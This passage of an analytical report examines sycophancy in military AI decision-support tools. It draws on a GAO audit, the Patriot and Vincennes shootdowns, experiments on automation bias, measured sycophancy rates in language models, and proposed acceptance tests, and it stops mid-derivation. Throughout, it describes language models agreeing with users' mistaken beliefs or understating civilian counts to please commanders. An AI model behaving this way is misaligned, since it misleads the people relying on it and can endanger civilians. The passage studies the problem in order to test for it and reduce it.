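The press accounts give the same numbers but differ on what the four respondents said about their requirements. KJZZ reported that the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes reported that no requirements for those cases matched the tenets. The second claim is stronger, since a programme with a few matching requirements would fit only KJZZ's description. Under either account, four teams were working from requirements that didn't reflect the department's own policy.

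The six teams that identified risks may have been the more careful ones. The other four said they had identified none, which could mean that their products were safe or that they hadn't looked hard. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring, and three answered "don't know". Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, but a team that plans to monitor its product would normally know that, so the "don't know" answers suggest that those three teams had no such plan. Without monitoring, nobody would notice if an update made a language model more inclined to agree with its users.

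A 2023 memo authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, in the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to GAO, the division's task is to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while reducing policy barriers. Division officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

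The division also organises a council in which the department's components discuss problems with Responsible AI. Military Times reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. Nearly all of the survey took place during the gap, so some answers may reflect an unusually bad year.

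In survey comments, the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A sycophancy test needs only the product's answers, so it would still be possible with a proprietary model. The lack of tools on classified systems could prevent such a test, because a targeting tool that runs only on a classified network can be checked only by a test program that also runs there.

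### What the survey cannot establish

Officials had counted 378 AI use cases across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO's ten cases are less than 3% of that count, and GAO warned that its findings do not generalise to the rest.

The answers are also self-reports, so an official's statement that a team has identified its risks does not show which risks it found, how it found them or whether it fixed them. The survey does not measure how accurate the ten products were or how often their users caught mistakes, and none of the answers in the published accounts concerns sycophancy. The survey also closed before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy and Congress's passage of section 1533. The audit is therefore good evidence of staff shortages and unfinished plans, but weak evidence about any particular tool.

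GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter, with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had done neither by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI, which remained open in May 2026.

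In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons learned, for example about testing requirements. An Army office that found that a planning assistant changed its answers to agree with its users would therefore be under no such requirement to record this for a Navy office about to buy the same model.

### The smaller test office

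In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended the office's contractor support. In his memo, he said an internal review had found redundant functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each of the 48 lost posts, so most of the savings must have come from ending contractor support. The office had relied on outside analysts for much of its technical work, so its capacity may have fallen by more than its headcount.

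Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and argued that it would leave the office unable to oversee important programmes properly. The armed services' own operational test agencies still carry out the tests, as supporters of the cut can point out, but the services also buy the equipment. The central office reports to the secretary and can compare a service's account of a trial with its own analysis.

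The staff cut matters for decision-support tools mainly because this office wrote Manual 5000.101 and has yet to extend it to generative AI. The department never set a date for the extension, so blaming the delay on the cut would be unfair without further evidence, though having half the staff is unlikely to help. It is unclear whether the office has recovered any of the posts.

### A targeting aid on paper

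In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) asked what a programme team would find if it tried to follow the rules, rather than auditing what programmes had done. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines camera images, radar and reports from intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human who decides. It closely resembles the target-list tool described earlier.

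They took this imaginary programme through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. At five points they checked whether the rules specified what to put in the required documents. They then took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps, to separate gaps specific to AI from those that affect all software.

They rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct mandate, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement. "Partial" meant the guidance was relevant but too vague for teams to apply consistently, and "absent" meant there was none.

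| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Where training data came from and how good the labels are |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the team also uses supplementary guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data and model went into each release |
| Management after delivery | Partial | What change in performance should trigger retraining |
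| Human oversight | Partial | At which review someone checks it, and by what criteria |

The core guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For Targeting AI, many of the necessary controls were in supplementary documents that a programme team does not have to complete. Even the good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance. The main instructions require a test strategy, but separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office explains how to test software whose performance varies with conditions. Lugo and Davis warn that a team that misses this guidance may fall back on "overly deterministic test logic", in which each input has one expected result. Such a team might ask only neutral questions, which cannot reveal sycophancy.

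GAO's audit suggests that the rating for human oversight is too high. The rating relies partly on the 2022 Pathway, a plan with 29 of its 64 lines of effort unfinished, so a programme team could be referred to tools or processes that don't yet exist.

Lugo and Davis acknowledge the study's clear limits. One person made all the ratings, the programme is fictional, and the analysis stops before development begins. The study assesses whether guidance is usable, and a skilled team might do well even with poor guidance. Its list of principal documents also omits Manual 5000.101. Including the manual would have shown that some of the AI-specific testing rules are binding, though not for language models.

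*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI. The Air Force has the most structured method, but it is set out in an informal guidebook that programme offices use inconsistently. The Army tends to manage an AI targeting aid as a component of the vehicle that carries it, so the vehicle's programme shapes the test plan.

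Courtney takes Manual 5000.101 into account and still finds no joint standard for what counts as enough evidence. Each service's test authority decides which statistical methods are valid, how many cases a test needs and which hostile scenarios to include. If the Air Force certifies a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to read the results before using a similar model for ship turbines.

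Courtney treats this mainly as duplicated work and proposes a tiered certification that all the services would recognise. That would save time, since permission to run new software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days. But duplication can help catch sycophancy, because a Navy team starting afresh might test a request from a mistaken analyst even if the Air Force never had. Under a shared certificate, no service would run that test if the Air Force had omitted it, unless the common standard included it.

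According to Courtney, the under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The same official oversees developmental testing and, since August 2025, the AI office, including its Responsible AI staff. One official can therefore be responsible for adopting AI quickly, checking it during development and granting exemptions from the checks.

### Patriot, 2003

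Accident inquiries describe what people did with a machine's output in much more detail than surveys do. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a missile hit a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In the first case, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, probably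 because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

The board found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Similarly, a test in which every alarm is real can show that operators respond quickly, but not whether they would reject a wrong classification.

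In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, and also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

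The task force recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with events they had not been briefed on. It also reported that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the department sent it to war, and it was puzzled that the fault these exercises revealed had never been properly fixed.

Automation bias explains part of the Tornado case, but sycophancy does not. The Patriot computer applied fixed criteria to a radar track, so it would have displayed the same false missile to a crew that expected a Tornado. Giving operators more influence over the software is a sensible remedy when they trust it too much, but it makes a sycophantic tool's answers worse when the operator is mistaken.

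### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter about to attack. The airliner had just left an airport that Iran's air force also used.

Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's recollections with data recorded by the ship's combat system, Aegis. Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft that was on the ground. Fogarty concluded that the officer relaying information about the track then unconsciously distorted it to fit the attack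 he expected. The report called this "scenario fulfillment", which is a form of confirmation bias. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Some later analysts suspect instead that the crew received accurate data about the wrong plane. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the incident, and the old number then passed to an American aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data. If that happened, the system's design deserves more of the blame than Fogarty gave it.

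Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and recommended studying how stress affects the crews of such ships. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the Navy should examine whether the large displays could show if an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work this out from numbers on smaller screens. In the terms used here, Aegis could pass verification because it met its specification, and still fail validation with a frightened crew. The Navy later funded a long research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which put teams through simulated encounters of this kind.

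The crew's belief that an F-14 was attacking changed what they reported to the captain but not what Aegis displayed, so this was not sycophancy either. If the crew had asked a sycophantic assistant about the contact and mentioned an F-14, the assistant might have described the aircraft as descending.

### What an inquiry into sycophancy would need

No public inquiry appears to have documented sycophancy in a fielded military tool. Armed forces have used language models in operations for only a short time, and investigations are slow and often secret, so the lack of documented cases is not evidence that the fault is rare.

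An error caused by sycophancy would also be harder to detect than the errors on the Vincennes. Fogarty's team could see that something had gone wrong because the ship's data contradicted the crew's accounts. If a sycophantic tool confirms an analyst's mistaken belief that a building is empty, the log will match her account, and an investigator who compares the two will find no discrepancy. The obvious explanation for the error would then be a bad satellite image.

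To find the real cause, the investigator would have to put the same request to the same version of the model with the analyst's opinion removed. That requires a record of her exact words, the evidence the tool had at the time and a preserved copy of the model. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement that programmes keep a record linking each release to its data, model and settings. If the supplier has since replaced the model through the cloud and kept no copy, nobody can run this test.

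## What experiments show about operators and language models

Experimenters can rerun a decision with one thing changed, which accident investigators can seldom do. They can give the same person good and bad advice, or ask a language model the same question with and without an opinion attached. Both kinds of experiment matter for the target list, because a false civilian count does harm only if the software produces it and the analyst accepts it.

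### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares their answers with those of 702 members of the public who did the same task in 2022. These 702 were the people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

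Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to look. A round had three steps:

1. The participant identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile.
2. An adviser, described as a member of the team, recommended an answer.
3. The participant saw their first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

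Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. No advice arrived in about one round in nine.

The experiment measured automation bias as switching to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. It used only the five easier rounds for this measure, because a careful participant could check the answer against the guide in those rounds. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%.

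Those percentages understate the risk from bad advice because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and Kahn and colleagues report 516. When they looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

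The same counting problem affects Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They put it at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The cadets' figure is 229 rejections in 516 rounds. If the AI was right in half of those rounds, cadets rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. But cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so many of them probably already had the correct answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

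What made cadets switch was the adviser's record. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% of the time when the adviser was still being tested. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public responded to neither distinction. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the ratios are safer to rely on than the levels.)

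Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random. The cadets could not have known that, and it was sensible of them to give weight to testing, but one sentence about it nearly doubled the rate at which they changed their minds. A supplier that has tested its product only on neutral questions can truthfully call it extensively tested, and analysts may then trust it more in situations the tests did not cover.

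### What the cadets' training explains

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works. Training may work, but the researchers did not assign it at random. All of the cadets and none of the public had West Point's education, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

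The cadets also differed from the public group in many other ways. The cadets were 72% male and the public group 43%. More cadets had studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, after many more people had used AI tools. They were also much better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, which is barely better than chance with two possible answers. Taking advice is reasonable for a person who has no idea which aircraft she is looking at, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

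After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and experience with it, the cadets still did better. The adjustment makes it less likely that skill or familiarity explains the whole difference, but it can't remove the effects of nationality, or of cadets caring more about the task because they expect to do similar work for a living. The authors say they cannot prove that training caused the difference, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

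To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a random half of a class and compare the two halves. Until someone does this with military staff, a buyer who relies on operator training cannot tell from the West Point study how many bad outputs it will catch.

### Military personnel who distrusted the machine

Israeli military personnel showed the opposite of automation bias in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 participants and a detailed replica of a real targeting system.

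Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is one study with clear limitations.

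This is probably the best evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever the computer suggests. But officers who are warier of a machine than of a colleague may still be unable to spot its mistakes, and the recommendations they reject might be the good ones.

People may also be more careful in a study than in a war. A reader of Schneier on Security cited press reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried decisions were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an experiment on individual operators would miss the cause of many errors, because the operators would have been following the rules.

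Detailed information helps if the details are true. But a language model can also write a detailed, plausible justification for a wrong figure, and operators might then lose the caution that would have protected civilians.

### Effort, expertise and time

Experiments on automation bias may exaggerate the problem because they often recruit people with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that matched their jobs.

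AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment. Rates in earlier medical studies were between 6% and 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

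The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. An analyst with forty entries left on a target list must similarly decide whether each one is worth the extra effort of going back to the imagery.

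Having a second person involved in a decision may help less than one would hope. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews had automated cues and others had only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews who had them followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A targeting cell that relies on a commander and a lawyer to question the analyst could lose some of that discussion once the software has given its answer.

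### Advice that agrees with the first judgement

An operator who rejects a correct output may distrust machines in general or may not believe that particular answer. For example, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, although the Navy's investigators blamed the crew's expectation of an attack. Experiments can separate these two explanations by varying whether the advice agrees with what the person already thinks.

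Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 lay people each judge eight short medical cases from a pool of twelve. Participants read a list of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, presented as an AI, then either endorsed their choice or recommended another, and they decided again. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance and randomly chose, for each participant, which cases would get agreement.

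| After the AI's advice | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% of the time | 45.7% of the time |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Estimated time to decide | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that automation bias alone could explain the first row, since people who defer to a machine will change their answer only when it disagrees with them. They base their case for confirmation bias on the other two rows. Agreement raised confidence by almost a full point, disagreement hardly lowered it, and people spent less time on advice they liked.

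The argument is weaker than it looks, because an unbiased person could produce the same confidence scores. Suppose she gives her first diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. She believes the AI is right 70% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick either wrong option. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) raises her confidence to 87.5%. If it names another diagnosis, that one becomes the most likely at 54%. She switches to it, and her confidence in her final choice is only six points lower than her confidence in her first.

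The paper's explanation better fits the people who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than it rose when the AI agreed. But these people had decided not to switch, so they were probably the most confident to begin with. The difference in time is also ambiguous, because reconsidering an answer takes longer than leaving it alone.

The experiment shows that agreement makes people more confident and quicker to move on, whether or not they are right. It cannot show how often this led them to make mistakes, because the researchers had no medical training and did not assess whether any diagnosis was correct.

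Pathologists can supply what is missing, since their answers have a known error. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the AI repeats an expert's own mistake, which the paper calls false confirmation. It has the same task, number of experts and two-week gap as the 2026 paper, so both probably analyse one experiment.

The researchers fitted a model to estimate how much weight the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each had in the final answer. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's mistaken one and wrong in the same direction, the AI's weight was 0.60 and the expert's was 0.25. When the two estimates were far apart, the AI's weight fell to 0.43 and the expert's rose to 0.47. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.87 when the AI's estimate was similar to the expert's and 3.24 when it was different.

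The researchers in this study sorted cases by agreement afterwards rather than randomising it, so the images on which human and machine agreed may simply have been clearer. They also kept only cases with a wrong final answer, which makes it hard to say how often agreement causes a mistake. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one the expert followed, so the weights are suggestive at best. The paper also cites a study of doctors assessing ear infections, in which almost none revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

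Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI overall, but they favoured advice that matched their own view less strongly. The researchers suggest that automation bias dominates when people are rushed. A commander with a target about to move might therefore accept a sycophantic answer either because it comes from the AI or because it matches the commander's own view.

### How to measure sycophancy in a model

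The experiments on operators treat the machine's advice as fixed, whereas a sycophancy test varies what the user says. There are two common ways to run such a test.

In one test for sycophancy, the evaluator asks a question neutrally, then asks it again with a user's opinion added. For questions with a right answer, the usual score is the share of correct neutral answers that become wrong when the user states a wrong view. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the evaluator has to ask each version several times and subtract the changes that occur even without the opinion. Adding an irrelevant remark of similar length to some requests also helps the evaluator check that the opinion, not the extra text, is changing the answer.

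For numerical estimates, psychologists have a formula that transfers neatly. They use "weight of advice" to describe how far a person moves towards an adviser:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A result of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. According to the 2026 pathology paper, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice, while general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54%.

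The same formula can measure a model if the roles are swapped. The first estimate is the model's neutral answer, the advice is the user's stated view and the final estimate is the model's answer after the user states that view. In the earlier example, the software would have estimated eight civilians, the analyst believed that the site was empty and the software gave her an estimate of two. The score is (2 − 8) ÷ (0 − 8), or 0.75, so the estimate moved three-quarters of the way to her belief. A negative score would mean that the estimate moved away from her belief, which is also a fault if her opinion didn't justify the change. The formula is undefined when the user already agrees with the neutral answer, so the evaluator has to leave those cases out.

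The second method is pushback. The evaluator waits for a correct answer, then objects without evidence, for example by writing "I don't think anyone lives there, check again". The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. This can reveal a model that answers correctly despite an opinion in the opening request but changes its answer when the user insists, as a tired analyst or an impatient commander might.

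Both methods need a control in which the user is right or supplies real evidence. Without one, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resisting pressure, even though it would be useless to an analyst with new evidence, such as a better photograph.

### Measured rates

Besides agreeing with users' stated opinions and objections, a model can endorse their actions or self-image, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call social sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on how such answers affect people.

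For a preprint published in October 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of text to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and used another language model to judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done.

| Material | Items | How often the models endorsed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for general personal advice | 3,027 | Well above the human rate of 39% |
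| Posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or irresponsible actions | 6,560 | 47% |

The Reddit figure is the easiest to interpret, because forum members had already judged each case. In about half of those cases, the models told users they were not at fault when the forum had decided they were. The forum can be wrong, and its members may be harsher than most people. Even so, users who wanted an honest second opinion would often have received one that was too favourable.

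These rates describe models available in 2025. The large developers have since released newer models, whose rates could be higher or lower. Stanford University (2026) reports that the team could modify models to make them less sycophantic, and that telling one to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. So a supplier that edits its standing instructions may change how a product responds to users, even without retraining the model.

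The preprint also reports two experiments on people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person others had judged to be wrong. They then read either a sycophantic answer or one that matched the human verdict. Those who read the sycophantic answer rated themselves about two points higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher and were less willing to apologise or repair the situation.

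Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI reduced the effect. These results give some support to the earlier worry that a sycophantic product would do well when testers measure users' confidence in it.

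### From personal disputes to target lists

The 51% rate on Reddit disputes does not predict how often a targeting assistant would return the civilian count its user expects. Whether someone behaved badly towards a friend is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a collateral-damage estimate comes from imagery and other data, which give the model a firmer basis for its answer. This evidence protects least against sycophancy when it is blurred or out of date, which is also when an analyst is most likely to offer a hunch.

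The form of the request also matters. People seeking personal advice tell a story from their own side, while a military tool might offer only a map and a menu, with no place to enter opinions, and so have little to be sycophantic about. If analysts can type questions freely, they may include the commander's view, which a model could treat as an instruction.

Suppliers also adapt models before selling them to armed forces. Further training on intelligence reports might teach a model to stay close to its sources. But Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer agreeable answers, which suggests that training a model on analysts' ratings could make it more sycophantic.

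Military users may be harder to mislead than the general public, and intelligence analysts may avoid putting the answer they want into the question. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect held across differences in personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, but they did not test people who assess evidence professionally. Because these points conflict, the consumer figures cannot set even a rough upper or lower limit for a military product. Testers can apply the paired-question method directly to a military product, and they can compare civilian counts without a second model to judge the answers.

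### When a sycophantic answer reaches a willing operator

Studies of automation bias count the people who give up a correct answer because a machine contradicts them. In sycophancy, the person starts out wrong and the machine fails to contradict them. The cadets' low rate of automation bias shows that they often resisted bad advice that went against their own judgement. This offers little reassurance about sycophancy, because a sycophantic answer would agree with their judgement.

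The weight-of-advice formula shows how the two tendencies combine. Suppose the analyst believes the site is empty, the evidence supports eight civilians, and she moves halfway towards whatever the tool tells her. A tool that ignores her opinion returns eight, and she settles on four. A tool with a sycophancy score of 0.75 returns two, and she settles on one. In general, if she moves a share *w* towards the tool's answer and the tool has already moved a share *k* towards hers, her belief shifts by only *w*(1 − *k*) of the distance between her first estimate and the one the evidence supports, which is one-eighth in this case. Training her to trust the tool more would raise *w*, but even complete trust would bring her only to two.

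This calculation uses invented values, and real operators will not use a fixed weight. An experiment to test what happens in practice would need trained operators, questions with known answers, and a model that responds to the operators' opinions. Each of the studies has some of these.

| Study | Participants | Source of the advice | Did researchers randomise agreement? | Known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
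| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and the public | Scripted, labelled AI or human | Not directly; they randomised whether the advice was right | Yes |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Lay people | Scripted, labelled AI | Yes | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 2024 | Pathology experts | Image-analysis AI | No, they sorted cases afterwards | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | The public | Language model | Yes | A community verdict in one experiment, none in the other |

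Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing the combination. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic language model and measured how much their judgement changed. But the participants were judging their own conduct, and an analyst counting civilians may not share their reasons for wanting to be in the right. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used a factual question, and their agreeing voice behaved like a perfectly sycophantic tool, endorsing whatever the participant had chosen and giving a reason for it. Their participants were lay people, and nobody can tell which of them the voice misled.

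The West Point data could fill part of the gap without a new experiment. In some rounds a cadet must have misidentified the aircraft and then received advice that repeated the mistake. Kahn and colleagues count only people who switched answers, so their analysis does not attribute an error to the AI when a cadet stayed wrong because it agreed. The researchers could compare these rounds with those in which the AI corrected the cadet, to see how often cadets kept a wrong answer in each case. Rounds in which a mistaken cadet received no advice would not work as a comparison, because cadets had no second chance to answer in them.

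## Whether a sycophancy test could be written into a contract

Several writers on military AI have named sycophancy as a risk, but most of their remedies would bind armed forces rather than suppliers. Kwik suggests that developers train models on exchanges in which someone challenges a false assumption, and penalise the models for agreeing when the user is wrong. He also suggests teaching officers to avoid phrasings that tend to draw agreement. Because he expects some sycophancy to remain, he adds tools and procedures to protect commanders' decisions from it.

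If some sycophancy always remains, a contract can't reasonably forbid it, because no honest supplier could promise to comply. Wavell Room (2025), a British defence commentary site, goes further and calls sycophancy a feature of the architecture, on the grounds that a language model produces plausible text and has no concept of truth. That is probably too strong, because Cheng and colleagues were able to make models less sycophantic by modifying them. On either view, a limit on how often sycophancy occurs is more realistic than a ban.

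Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, makes the most elaborate proposals in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*. He wants staffs to do "Dissent Mode" runs, instructing the AI to argue against the commander's preferred plan. They would also run independent models with different starting assumptions, and a human would step in when the models give conflicting answers about a strike. Before an operation, the commander would write down which observations would prove the plan's assumptions wrong.

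These are sensible habits for a staff, but they don't measure anything about the product. A model told to disagree will find objections to a good plan as well as a bad one, and its answers don't show how it behaves when nobody asks for dissent. Srivatsan's evidence is also thin. He blames sycophantic planning tools when he explains why American and Israeli planners didn't expect Iran's attacks on Gulf energy infrastructure in 2026, but he doesn't compare what the tools produced for commanders with different preferences. His own account also includes another explanation, that Iran had behaved differently in the data from 2015 to 2024.

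Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a Pentagon-wide acquisition framework to ensure that decision-support tools resist manipulation by an adversary and reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators. Suppliers might also have to provide a readable and faithful record of the system's reasoning, and state where nobody can interpret it.

### Following intent without adopting beliefs

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy as a form of misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives that differ from those of its operators. On this view, a tool that tells a commander what he wants to hear has failed to follow his intent, even though a duty to follow that intent may at first seem to encourage sycophancy.

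This works only if "intent" means what the commander is trying to achieve and excludes what he believes. The tool should respect his decisions on objectives, priorities, limits on the use of force and how much risk to accept, but he doesn't decide facts such as how many people are in a building or whether a bridge can carry a tank. If a contract requires faithfulness to intent without making this distinction, a tester could give full marks to a tool that repeats the commander's factual mistake.

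Some instructions should change the tool's plan but not its estimate. "Plan on the basis that the building is empty" is an order to adopt an assumption, and a staff may have good reason to give it, for example to prepare for the hours after an evacuation. The tool should write the plan on that assumption and also report that the latest image shows eight people.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of sycophancy that is harder to test for than agreement with a user's stated opinion. A tool plays down its estimate of collateral damage because an accurate one would complicate the mission. The tool can infer from the mission which answer would be welcome, without anyone claiming that the building is empty. To catch this, a tester needs pairs of requests with the same imagery but different stakes. In one request, the building contains a high-priority target, and in the other, the staff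 want to use it as a field hospital. The tool should estimate the same number of civilians in both.

### An invented acceptance test

The following test and its numbers are invented for illustration. Testers assemble 200 cases, each containing images and reports about one building, and they know whether anyone lives there. When they ask the tool neutrally whether the building is inhabited, it gets 170 cases right.

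They then repeat those 170 cases with an added sentence in which the operator states the wrong answer and gives no reason for it. In 34 cases the tool changes its answer to the operator's. That is 34 ÷ 170, or 20%. With a different set of 170 buildings the figure would have come out a little differently, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 170) = 0.06

The tool's true rate is therefore somewhere between about 14% and 26%, at 95% confidence.

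Some of the 34 changes might have happened without the operator's remark, since the 170 cases will include a few that the tool got right by luck. So the testers also rerun the neutral question. If the tool switches to the wrong answer in 6 of the 170 reruns, the change due to the remark is (34 − 6) ÷ 170, or about 16.5%.

Suppose the contract requires the supplier to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. The testers ask how likely a good result would be if the true rate were exactly 5%, and they accept the product only if the answer is 5% or less. The chance of exactly *x* changes in *n* cases follows the binomial formula, in which C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* cases out of *n*:

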